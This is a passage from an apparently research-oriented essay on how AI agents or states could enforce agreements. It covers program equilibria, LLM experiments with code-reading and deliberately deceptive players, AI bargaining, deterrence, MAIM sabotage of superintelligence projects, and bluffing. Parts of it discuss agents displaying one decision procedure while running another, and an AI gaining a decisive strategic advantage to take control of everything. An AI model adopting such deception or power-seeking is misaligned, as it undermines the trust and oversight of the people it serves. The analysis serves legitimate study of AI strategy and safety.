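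Kalai and colleagues accept that so many equilibria create a coordination problem. They compare it to an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They expect that talking beforehand would usually solve this, but A and B would have to discuss whether to sign the 90 to 10 contract or the 50 to 50 one, which is their original dispute. They also suggest designing a set of devices that supports only "fair" outcomes, but no authority could confine A and B to that set.

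Unequal divisions become less stable if the penalty is uncertain. Suppose B thinks A's weapons have a 15% chance of failing, in which case B could seize all 100. Breaching then has an expected value of 15 to B, which is enough to tempt it if its share is 10, but not if its share is 50.

### Programs that do not have to match

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that exact matching is extremely fragile. If someone in another community wrote a slightly different version of Tennenholtz's program, the two versions would defect against each other. Even an extra space in one of the program texts would break the bargain between A and B.

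In 2014, Barasz and others proposed programs that try to prove what their opponent will do. One of these, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, which seems to require an endless chain of proofs. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, removes this difficulty. Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate.

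1. If C has a proof, both programs find it and cooperate, so C is true.
2. The proof system can establish step 1 by examining the two programs, so it proves "if C has a proof, then C is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this about a statement also proves the statement itself.
4. C therefore has a proof, and both programs find it and cooperate.

A real program can't search forever. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study a version that considers only proofs up to a fixed length. Critch and others had already shown that two copies of it cooperate if the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues set out the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

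A could submit a program that looks for a proof that B's program will take only its agreed share. Two such programs could cooperate even if their code differed. But Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about a program that is hard to interpret, such as a large neural network. A's program would then use the weapons against a rival that meant to comply, simply because it found no proof. A and B might avoid this by designing their procedures to be easy to analyse, if they could do so without losing too much capability.

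*Running the other program.* *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simpler method. A program cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act against it and does the same. Without the small chance of cooperating immediately, two such programs would simulate each other forever. If ε is 0.05, there are 19 nested simulations on average. The last one cooperates without simulating further, the one above it copies this, and so on up to the real programs, so both cooperate. Oesterheld compares the method to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

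The method works even on programs that nobody can interpret, if the agent has enough computing power to run them. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, supporters of the method consider it more robust than looking for proofs and easier to understand.

However, because this method makes some choices at random, cheating sometimes goes unpunished. Suppose A's program uses the method with an ε of 0.05 to enforce a division that gives A 90 and B 10, and that B gets all 100 if it tries to seize everything and A's program does not use the weapons. If B's program always tries this, A's program uses the weapons 95% of the time. B can then expect only 5, so it does better to comply and get 10.

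But B's program could make the attempt at random half of the time. The simulation and the real run use different random numbers, so B may comply in the simulation and cheat in the real run. A's program uses the weapons with probability 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. If it doesn't, B gets 55 on average, so B can expect 0.525 × 55, or about 29, compared with 10 for complying. With a 50-50 split, B could gain at most about 0.03 by cheating at random, whatever probability it chose.

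Cooper and colleagues improve on the method by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program can then simulate a series of earlier encounters, respond to the whole history, and penalise any program that uses private random numbers. They prove that such programs can support any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than the lowest level the others can hold it to. Without shared random numbers, simulation can't support every agreement that exact matching can.

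The shared sequence of random numbers also helps when there are more than two agents. In Oesterheld's original method, if a program simulated two others, each simulation would lead to almost two more on average, so the process might never end. If the program simulated only one of them, chosen at random, it could see that agent defect without knowing whether the agent was punishing an earlier defection by the third. The shared sequence lets every simulation stop at the same depth.

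### Experiments with programs and written strategies

Early attempts to have programs read each other's code went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that programs in a 2013 open tournament received each other's source code, but the top three ignored it and played at random. Language models have since made it much easier to analyse an unfamiliar program.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can predict a strategy's behavior from its code, using 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models read each strategy's code and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time on the original code, 88.0% after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84.2% after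 they scrambled every name. Strategies that made random choices were harder to predict.

An error rate of 12% would be far too high if a misreading could trigger the weapons. Newer models may do better, but these strategies came from a public library, and most were not written to mislead a reader.

In a second experiment, the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs for both players. Each of the ten runs had ten rounds, and before writing a new program each player could read the opponent's previous one. Some players were told only to maximise their payoff. Others had to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third group could deceive whenever it helped.

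The deceptive players did not do much better than their opponents, and they exploited the cooperative ones only moderately. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards, as the players increasingly relied on what they had already seen. Only 9.9% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated populations in which the more successful types spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative players and populations of deceptive players were both stable. In a game of collecting coins on a grid, players that simply maximised their payoff took over. Reading code therefore made cooperation possible without guaranteeing it, much as the folk theorem suggests. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner caution that they studied only two games, each with two players, and that the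 models had probably read about similar strategies in training.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also has a language model read an opponent's code, write the best response it can, and improve it over several attempts. The method worked in several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. The players in these games mostly want the same thing, so we can learn little about threats from the results.

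Glass replaced code with written descriptions. In each encounter, one strategy is the "dictator" and either shares a sum equally or takes all of it. A language model reads both descriptions and determines which choice the dictator's strategy implies. Glass had nine strategies play both roles against one another and against copies of themselves.

The seven strategies that considered the other's description scored higher than the two that did not. "Mirror", which shares only with strategies that would share with it, scored 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking. Claude Opus 4.6 made the original 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of them, and Claude Fable 5 with 78.

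When two Mirrors meet, it is consistent for both to share or for both to take. The language model chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the model rather than to the strategies. A population in which everyone always takes is still a Nash equilibrium, because nobody can gain by being the only one to share.

Two of the strategies punish different agents. One, the "cooperation coalition", takes from defectors and from anyone who shares with them. The other, "Chivalry", treats each strategy as that strategy would treat someone who always shares. The coalition punishes agents that always share, because they also share with defectors, so Chivalry punishes the coalition. Glass simulated strong competition from 2,000 random starting populations. In about 80% of cases the coalition survived and Chivalry almost vanished, and in the other 20% the reverse happened. Two agents could therefore both be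 committed to punishing breaches and still punish each other. The worst penalty in this game is to receive nothing, so the results don't show how such strategies would fare with weapons that could destroy both sides.

In Duclaux and colleagues' model, each program receives a set of probabilities for what the other program might be, so its knowledge of the other can range from complete to none. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that emerged from simulated evolution.

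### Bargaining before the programs are known

In most of these models, both sides submit a complete program at the same moment, and theorists look for equilibria. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) starts from program games but does not assume that agents commit simultaneously or reach an equilibrium. Its model has two phases, separated by time T, the first moment when each agent knows which single program the other has committed to.

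After T, the programs bargain. Each reports what it demands and what it will do if they fail to agree. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resources accordingly. If both lock in incompatible demands, each agent does what its program specified for that case, which might mean leaving the resources alone or starting a war.

DiGiovanni describes a program that demands everything if it can prove the other program will eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if the two sides disagree. If A and B both used it, neither could find such a proof, and they could settle on 50 each. The same program would take all 100 from one that accepted anything.

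Before T, an agent can do three things:

- commit to limits on the program it will use, or to a single program;
- open or close a channel through which it learns about the other's commitments;
- prepare, for instance by thinking about strategy or developing new ways to make commitments.

A partial commitment lets an agent make some decisions early and leave the rest until it knows more. A could bind itself never to accept less than 40, but wait to choose a program until it had studied B. It could also hand its remaining decisions to a successor that was trained to follow a particular decision theory or that had a surrogate goal. A surrogate goal is an added goal meant to draw threats away from what A really values. DiGiovanni also counts a resolution to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment.

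An agent that is not yet ready to commit can protect itself by closing the channel through which it would learn of the other's commitments. Suppose A wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove to B that it will. In the meantime, B might commit to demanding 70, hoping that A will see this and give way. If A shows B that it has closed the channel, B has less reason to commit, because A won't see the commitment. Schelling made the same point about kidnappers who cannot reach the family. But B could close its channel too, and the two might then commit to incompatible demands.

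For simplicity, DiGiovanni still assumes that all commitments are fully credible, there is no private information, only two agents interact at a time, and human developers' choices play no part. But the agents need not maximise expected utility or follow any particular decision theory. They may gain new abilities over time, and may be unable to read each other's code or make complex conditional commitments.

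The agents may also be wrong about each other, which DiGiovanni considers one of the most important starting points for a theory of AI bargaining. Suppose failure would destroy everything, and A can demand either 50 out of 100, which it is sure B will accept, or 70. Demanding 70 is better for A if it thinks the probability that B's program will accept 30 is above 50 / 70, or about 0.71. If A puts this probability at 0.8 but B has already committed to taking no less than 50, both lose everything, even though each program would have been part of an equilibrium with a different counterpart.

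A reader commenting on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggested a rule under which such clashes would destroy only part of the 100 units at stake. Agent A would destroy whatever B took beyond what A's demand left over, plus another half unit of B's share for every unit by which A's final share fell short of its demand. B would do the same to A. If both demanded 51, each would end up with 47. If A demanded 70 and B demanded 50, A would end up with 30 and B with 10. A would lose 20 by demanding 70 instead of 50, so the rule would still discourage excessive demands, but 40 of the 100 units would survive the mistake.

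## When the fear of retaliation keeps an agreement in force

Few agents can read each other's decision procedures and also be sure that those procedures control the weapons. Without that assurance, A and B are back to a 70 to 30 division, which B can break by seizing 20 and A can enforce only by imposing a penalty of 50 afterwards. The agreement lasts as long as B believes the chance of retaliation is above 0.4.

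### Detection, survival and action

The chance of retaliation is, as before, the chance that A detects the breach, times the chance that its weapons survive, times the chance that it then uses them. If B puts these at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, the result is

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378

B can expect 31.1 from a breach and 30 from compliance, so it breaches. If A's weapons have a 0.7 chance of surviving instead of 0.6, the product rises to 0.441. B can then expect just under 28 from a breach, so the agreement holds.

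Perfect detection would also have been enough, and so would certainty that A would act. The chance that A's weapons survive is different because B can lower it by attacking them first, at a time of its choosing. A therefore has to estimate how likely its weapons are to survive the attack best designed to destroy them.

Weapons that are easy to destroy can also ruin the bargain even when neither side wants to cheat. In an ordinary war, A wins with probability 0.7. If attacking first raises either side's chance of winning by s, A will accept no less than 60 + 100s in peace, and B no less than 20 + 100s. At s = 0.05, A's share can still be anywhere from 65 to 75. At 0.1, only a 70 to 30 split satisfies both. At 0.15, A wants at least 75 and B at least 35, a total of 110 when there is only 100 to divide, so each side does better by attacking first.

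### The ability to strike second

The strategist Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to strike back after an attack, which matching the enemy's weapons does not provide. Many commentators then believed that war had become irrational simply because both superpowers had nuclear weapons. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that attacking a country with ten hydrogen bombs would be folly even for an enemy with ten thousand. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs first had to survive. Even if their bombers were dispersed and well sheltered, he put the chance that any one of them would survive a huge attack at about one in a million.

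Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must

- operate in peacetime at a bearable cost, without accidents or false alarms;
- survive the enemy's attack;
- make and communicate the decision to retaliate;
- reach enemy territory;
- get past the enemy's active defences;
- destroy its targets in spite of shelters and evacuation.

If a force had a 0.83 chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles, its chance of clearing all five would be 0.39, which is too low to deter B. An attacker can also study all the hurdles and concentrate on the weakest. Spreading weapons over more bases helps only up to a point, because an extra base may cost far more than the extra weapon needed to destroy it.

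Wohlstetter doubted that new missiles would solve the problem. The Defense Post (2024) concludes that the balance was not delicate, because the United States soon deployed Minuteman and Polaris missiles that could survive a Soviet attack. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a set of lecture notes, dates mutual deterrence only from 1968, when both sides had a secure second strike. This history supports Wohlstetter's view that deterrence requires forces able to survive a first strike better than it supports his doubts about the new missiles.

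A could meet the condition in the same way. If it had ten hidden sites, each with a 0.1 chance of surviving, at least one would survive with probability 0.65. That is just enough to deter B if one site can inflict the whole loss of 50 and the other two factors stay at 0.9 and 0.7. But the calculation assumes the sites fail independently. If B can cut a command link that all of them share, A may be no more likely to retaliate with ten sites than with one.

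### Repeated dealings and the temptation to forgive

B may also lose future gains from the agreement if it cheats. Suppose a new 100 arrives every year. B receives 30 of it under the agreement and can take 50 in a year by cheating. After any breach, the two fight over the resources of every later year, with an expected 60 a year for A and 20 for B. Game theorists call this permanent retaliation a grim strategy. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* points out that the backward reasoning of the chain store paradox fails here, because there is no last year to start from.

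Let δ be the value to B today of one unit next year. It is below 1 if B is impatient or thinks that the dealings may end. B complies if

30 / (1 − δ) ≥ 50 + 20δ / (1 − δ)

which is true when δ is at least two thirds. If B discounts next year by 5% and sees a 25% chance that the dealings will end before then, δ is about 0.71 and B complies. If it sees a 35% chance, δ is about 0.62 and B cheats.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, raised a difficulty with threats of this kind. After B has cheated, endless war would give the two sides 60 and 20 a year, while returning to the agreement would give them 70 and 30, so both prefer to return. If B foresees this, the threat of war won't deter it from cheating.

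Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its possible continuations is worse for both players than another. The grim strategy fails this test. To pass, a punishment must leave the victim at least as well off as the agreement did, so that the victim has no reason to call off the punishment. It must also leave the offender worse off than before, even if the offender refuses to cooperate with it.

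A fine can meet both requirements. Suppose that after a breach B must accept 20 a year instead of 30 for three years, while A receives 80 a year. Suppose also that A guards its holdings well enough to limit B to 25 in any year it refuses the fine, and that each refusal restarts the three years. With δ at 0.9, the fine reduces B's payoff by 24.4 in present value, more than the 20 it gained by cheating. Refusing would gain B at most 5 at once and lose it at least 7.3 later, so B accepts the fine. A has no wish to forgive B, since A receives 80 a year while the fine lasts.

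Farrell and Maskin showed that such punishments can support an agreement if the players are patient enough. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in the proof and repaired it under slightly stronger conditions. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, proved that almost every two-player game with finitely many actions has an efficient renegotiation-proof equilibrium when the players are patient. Agreements can therefore last even if the players can forgive each other, but they can't be enforced by a threat of mutual ruin that both sides would want to withdraw.

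None of this helps if one breach can end the relationship. Suppose B could launch an attack that would give it all 100 every year from then on if it succeeded, and leave the two sides at war, with B averaging 20 a year, if it failed. The attack is worthwhile for B if its chance of success is above one in eight. Greater patience would not make B comply, because the gains from success would last as long as the losses from failure.

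The only remaining deterrent is the threat of retaliation by whatever survives of A. If retaliation would leave B with nothing, B gives up 30 for a chance at 100 by attacking, so the probability of retaliation has to exceed 0.7, instead of 0.4, to deter B. Even if A is certain to detect such an attack, a 0.8 chance that enough of A survives to retaliate and a 0.8 chance that it is willing to do so give a probability of only 0.64, which is below the threshold. A's willingness then has to come from a device, a changed goal or a policy it adopted earlier.

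### When one side is growing stronger

An agreement that suits both sides today may not suit them after their relative strength changes. Suppose A and B have 100 units of resources to divide in each of two periods. A would win a war now with probability 0.7. If they stay at peace, B will grow, and A's chance will fall to 0.2. Each side loses 10 units if they fight, and whoever wins a war in the first period keeps the resources of both periods.

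In the second period, war would be worth 10 to A and 70 to B. If they evenly split the 20 they save by not fighting, A gets 20 and B gets 80.

| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War in the first period | 130 | 50 | 180 |
| Peace, with A taking everything in the first period | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Peace, with B bound to 70–30 now and 65–35 later | 135 | 65 | 200 |

A does better by attacking now, even if B offers it all of the first 100. Both would prefer the last row to war, but once B is stronger, it will want 80 and A will have no way to hold it to 35. B has broken no agreement and may sincerely intend to keep its word, but it cannot bind its later self.

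Goldstein uses the same two-round structure to explain preventive war, and adds that the rising side may see the attack coming and strike first. This happens even if both sides know each other's strength exactly. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* traces several apparently different causes of war to large, rapid shifts of power. Fearon had treated preventive war and disputes over things that bring power as two of the main commitment problems. Goldstein repeats Fearon's example of the Golan Heights, where control of the high ground would have decided later conflicts. If A gave B a region worth 10 that also raised B's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.5, A would lose a further 20 when they next negotiated.

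The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Suppose the same 200 arrives in five instalments of 40, and A's chance of winning falls by 0.125 between instalments, from 0.7 to 0.2. At the start of the second round, A is still fairly strong and can expect 92 from the rest of the bargain, so it needs only 38 of the first 40 to match the 130 it would get from war. B prefers this to war, because it expects 68 later and would get only 50 from fighting. Goldstein cites a later paper by Fearon for the general point that rational agents may be able to keep bargaining through continuous shifts.

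Goldstein gives three reasons why the strength of AI systems may not change smoothly: they improve with more data and computing power, they sometimes acquire abilities suddenly as they grow, and they may come to improve themselves. Limits on self-improvement, an obvious remedy, are hard to negotiate because any compromise that allows some self-improvement also allows some shift in power. For two superintelligences, the danger is greatest if one expects the other to make a discovery it cannot match.

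Rivals could make an agreement before they know which of them will gain the advantage. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers two great powers with equal chances of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to take control of everything. The winner would have 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each power values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal division would give it 5,000. The gain from a deal shrinks as one side becomes more likely to win, and a side with more than about a 92% chance would reject an equal division.

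Even if two sides reach an agreement early, the one that later pulls ahead will have reason to break it. The agreement would also depend on untested methods of enforcement. Forethought also worries that people would sign away enormous resources before thinking carefully about what they value, and suggests limits on how much they could commit and ways to cancel deals that were unwise from the start. Allowing cancellation would make a deal between A and B safer to sign, but it would also give the loser grounds to dispute the deal.

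### Distance and delay

If A and B are many light years apart, news of a breach takes years to reach A, and A's response takes at least as long to reach B, which profits in the meantime. Suppose B gets 30 a year if it complies. If it breaches, it gets 50 a year until the response arrives and 20 a year afterwards. B complies only if it values a unit received when the response arrives at least two thirds as much as a unit received now.

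| Distance in light years | Earliest response, in years | Highest annual discount at which B complies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 2% |
| 100 | 200 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.02% |

The discount includes any chance that the relationship will end for other reasons. At 1,000 light years, a yearly chance of one in 4,000 that something else destroys A's ability to respond would undermine the threat, even if B were perfectly patient.

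Distance also makes shifts of power harder to manage. If A and B are 100 light years apart, A sees B as it was a century ago and has to guess how much B has grown since.

Distance can protect A's weapons. An attack that crosses 100 light years at 90% of light speed takes 111 years, while light from the launch takes 100, so A has 11 years of warning if it can see the launch. A could also station forces near B to retaliate quickly. A would be too far away to direct them, so they would have to be devices or successors that act on their own, and B might take them for the start of an attack.

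### Substitutes for late punishment

A and B could avoid some of these problems by trading in small steps. Suppose each has something that the other values twice as much, and they exchange it one unit at a time. In each step, an agent gives up 1 and receives 2. An agent that kept its own unit would gain 1 more, but the other would then stop trading. It therefore keeps trading if it thinks the chance of another step is at least one half. Neither agent has to carry out a threat that would also harm itself. The method fails at the last step if both can foresee it, and it fails for things that can't be handed over in parts, such as a design for disarming the other side.

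Forethought applies the idea to growth. Two powers would expand in proportion and respond to small violations before they became large. Forethought gives three conditions for this to work: each side can observe the other's resources and capabilities, no single act of defection can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. The nuclear treaties SALT and START relied on satellites and inspections to meet the first condition. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that both sides stayed vulnerable, which made defection less attractive. But the technology for breaking away might be easy to build in secret, and then the first two conditions would not be met.

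An agreement could also cover only the next 20 years, say, and leave the rest for later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know what the resources would be worth to them. But the new terms will favour whichever side is stronger when the old ones run out. Both sides may race to become the stronger one, and the agreement may collapse before it expires.

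Collateral works without any decision to fight. If A can keep something B handed over in advance, A gains from punishing a breach instead of losing by it. With a 0.9 chance of detection, collateral worth more than 22.2 to B would deter it from seizing 20, even if A never used its weapons. If A's threat of retaliation is already at 0.378, adding collateral worth 2 is enough to deter B.

A might, however, keep the collateral even if B has done nothing wrong. A gets 70 from the agreement and would get 60 from war, so it would be tempted to keep the collateral and fight if the collateral were worth more than 10 to it. The economist Oliver Williamson, who studied how firms use hostages to support trade, saw that the best hostage is one its owner values highly and its holder has little use for. Agents with different goals should be able to find such collateral, since B may value things that mean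 nothing to A.

The arrangement has other weaknesses. B could retake the collateral by force, or keep a copy if the collateral is information. As B grows richer, losing 22 will matter less to it. A could also use the collateral as a threat in the next negotiation. If A could destroy something worth 22 to B without losing anything itself, then by Nash's formula it could demand 11 more. B would therefore want collateral from A in return.

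Forethought suggests another version, in which each side gives AI systems the power to damage its own holdings if it breaks the deal. The victim then doesn't need surviving weapons or the will to use them. But each side would have to check that the other's system works that way, which may be as hard as checking the other side's conduct directly.

A and B could instead build a successor together and give it enough force to hold both of them to the terms. Forethought argues that human powers have never managed to create a world police because whoever captured it would control everything. An AI enforcer might be easier to trust if both sides designed it and could verify its motives. The danger comes during construction, when either side might hide a flaw in the design or seize the successor after it becomes useful but before it can defend itself. Whichever side disarms first also has to trust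 the other to follow. A and B could merge their functions gradually, as European states did with trade policy and currency, so that each came to depend on the other. But this brings back the problem that one of the steps could make one side strong enough to stop cooperating.

Third parties can add to the threat. If A retaliates with probability 0.378 and a third agent, C, would do so independently with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one of them retaliates is 0.44, which is enough to deter B. The two chances may not be independent, though, because C may overlook the same breaches as A. C would also bear the losses of a war over resources that are not its own, and B could offer it part of the 20 to stay out. A coalition strong enough to punish any member could also attack one that had kept the agreement. If a breach would give B a decisive advantage over everyone, B would have no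 reason to fear sanctions or a bad reputation afterwards.

Forethought is unsure whether any combination of these methods could enforce an agreement between great powers, but is more hopeful than not. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also favour cooperation between states, but they find few concrete proposals for enforcing it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States that distrust such arrangements might try to stop a rival from becoming strong enough to break them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed a scheme for this called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival making a bid for superintelligence would sabotage the project, first with covert action or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with physical attacks on data centres. If every state expected this response, none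 would make a bid.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is preemption, not retaliation. MAIM treats an earlier act as the offence, much as Schelling suggested punishing people for carrying weapons. Their main example of an act that would justify sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. The scheme also relies on data centres being large, expensive and hard to hide.

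Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND object that a state loses about as much by stopping its project as by having it sabotaged. Suppose the project would be worth 40 more to B than abstaining. If sabotage destroys only the project, B is no worse off for having tried, and no probability of sabotage below 1 deters it. If sabotage costs B a further 10, it has to be more than 80% likely to deter B. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend resources on protecting its project, might choose less dangerous methods, and would reveal its intentions by how it reacted to mild sabotage.

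Other critics doubt that states could tell when to act, because progress may come in many small steps. Abecassis also argues that a recursion could finish in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that an ambiguous threat can still deter. They give the example of American generals, who have hinted at a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without defining the threshold, and note that no rival has tested the threat. The example is weaker than it looks, because an attack that shuts down a power grid is much easier to recognise than research that has become slightly too automated.

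Mazarr, a RAND researcher, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Cold War stability came from each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, which made striking first pointless, whereas MAIM depends on each side being able to strike first. He also doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and fears that the two would watch each other with "an intensity verging on paranoia". He would rather harden and disperse AI infrastructure so that nobody gains by attacking it. Hendrycks and Khoja think hardening could look like a drastic escalation. They find comparisons with nuclear deterrence mostly unhelpful, since MAIM needs neither retaliation nor proof of who carried out the sabotage.

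Mazarr's objection is persuasive on stability. The more easily each side can destroy the other's projects, the more it gains by doing so first while protecting its own. But his alternative works only if progress towards superintelligence is as gradual as he expects. If progress is sudden, a hardened project could give one side the decisive advantage that MAIM is meant to prevent.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the case for MAIM into three claims and estimates each, taking the United States as the leader:

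- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence: about 70%.
- China will then act forcefully enough to delay the American project by at least six months: about 60%.
- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war: about 60%.

Together these estimates give about 25%. The figures are one person's judgement, but the structure shows how the claims depend on each other. China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to escalate, and the United States is less likely to race if it expects China to act.

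Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect any such regime to be temporary. Better algorithms and chips would eventually make large data centres unnecessary, leaving fewer visible targets. If projects also became resistant to cyberattack, states would have only missiles left to attack with, and one might fire them at a data centre because of a mistaken report. They still think deterrence deserves further study, because a race without it could also lead to nuclear war.

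Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the danger of losing control of superintelligence would not restrain both sides without threats. In a simplified version of the model, the first to deploy wins 100 if all goes well. With probability r there is a disaster, and each side loses D, whoever causes it. Deploying first is worth 100(1 − r) − rD, and letting the rival deploy first is worth −rD. The disaster term is the same in both cases, so an agent prefers to go first however large D is.

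The result depends on the rival deploying anyway, with the same risk, and on the loser getting nothing. If waiting would persuade the rival to wait too, the disaster no longer cancels out of the comparison between deploying and waiting. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who study the decision to start a race, found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Both results fit Myerson's rule that harm deters an act only if the act makes the harm more likely.

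### Whether a leader could escape retaliation

The case for sabotage rests partly on the claim that a state with superintelligence would have nothing to fear from a second strike. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a state might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether, through missile defences, cyberweapons or as yet unforeseen inventions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe more specific routes. AI-based intelligence might locate hidden missiles and submarines, and swarms of autonomous weapons might disable them or their command systems.

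Delaney is more doubtful that a leader would escape retaliation. States can keep nuclear command systems off outside networks, and an attempt to block every launcher with tiny drones would probably miss some, so dozens of warheads might still get through. If A has 200 weapons and B has an independent 99% chance of disabling each, B has only a 13% chance of disabling them all. Escape is most plausible if a single attack could disable every weapon, for instance by corrupting the command system. However, a few surviving weapons would inflict less than the full loss, so B might accept the risk if it stood to gain everything.

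The size of the lead also matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that an advanced system might dominate rivals far behind it but not those only slightly behind. Laggards may be able to steal the leader's models, or attack before the lead becomes decisive. If two superintelligences have similar abilities, improvements in hiding weapons could match improvements in finding them, and no source establishes which would advance faster.

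Even a false belief that the leader will soon be able to disarm its rival can be dangerous. If A expects its weapons' chance of survival to fall from 0.7 to 0.3 next year, it also expects the chance of retaliation to fall from 0.441 to 0.189, which would no longer deter B from seizing 20. This gives A the same motive to attack this year that any declining power has, whether or not B could have found the weapons.

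## Threats that cannot be verified

B decides whether to keep the agreement based on its estimate of the chance that A would retaliate. If B cannot check that estimate, A may be tempted to bluff, and B may ignore a threat that A would carry out.

### Three things to check

An agent may want to verify three separate things: whether its rival has the weapon, whether the rival is bound to use it, and whether the rival has kept the agreement.

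An agent can prove that it has a weapon by testing it or by letting the other side examine it. Either can make the weapon less useful. If A's weapon exploits an unknown flaw in B's software, B will repair the flaw once it has seen the weapon work. A hidden launch site is easier to destroy after inspectors have visited it. Some weapons can be demonstrated with less risk of this, for instance by destroying something worthless far away.

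A successful test of a weapon doesn't show that its owner is committed to using it against a rival. Evidence of that commitment could come from the owner's decision procedure, training history, or past conduct, or from an automatic device that controls the weapon. If B can read A's procedure reliably, the results on program games apply. But the procedure that A displays may not be the one that runs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lists this among the practical obstacles to its proposal. A could show B one program and run another, replace the program after the inspection, or keep a separate means of overriding it.

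Leskelä adds that an agent could secretly change something in its surroundings that would later let it break its word, and then rebuild itself to be easy to read. Ruling this out would be hard because B would have to search far more than A's mind. B might also see the real procedure and fail to understand it. Leskelä points out that researchers have mapped all 302 neurons of a nematode worm but still mostly cannot explain how they work together. B would therefore judge A's honesty partly by A's origins, history and small inconsistencies in behaviour.

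The other side's breaches usually leave traces, because forces move and resources change hands. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that a state can prove it isn't building weapons by giving its rival enough access to its territory. It can't prove its resolve this way, because no amount of access shows what its government would do in a crisis.

### A model of bluffing

Suppose B threatens to destroy everything on both sides unless A accepts 50 instead of 70. Refusing leaves A with nothing if B is bound to carry out the threat, and with 70 if B is bluffing. If A thinks the probability that B is bound is p, refusing has an expected value of 70 × (1 − p). A yields only if this is less than 50, which requires p to be above 20/70, or about 0.29.

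Ten percent of the agents A might meet in B's position are bound and always make the threat. The other 90% can choose. Such an agent gets 30 if it makes no threat and 50 if its bluff works. If A refuses, the bluffer backs down and loses 5, perhaps in reputation, which leaves it with 25.

If every unbound agent bluffed, only 10% of threats would be real and A would refuse them all, so bluffing would lose 5 each time. If none of them bluffed, A would yield to every threat, and bluffing would gain 20. In equilibrium, unbound agents therefore bluff some of the time and A yields some of the time:

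1. *How often they bluff.* A is indifferent between yielding and refusing only if 2/7 of threats are real. Real threats occur in 10% of encounters, so threats of both kinds must occur in 0.1 / (2/7) = 35% of encounters. Bluffs make up the remaining 25%. Unbound agents are 90% of the total, so each bluffs with probability 0.25 / 0.9, or about 28%.
2. *How often A yields.* If A yields with probability y, a bluff gains 20 with probability y and loses 5 with probability 1 − y. These balance when 20y = 5(1 − y), so y is 0.2.
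3. *How often the threat ends in destruction.* This happens when A meets a bound agent and refuses, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%.

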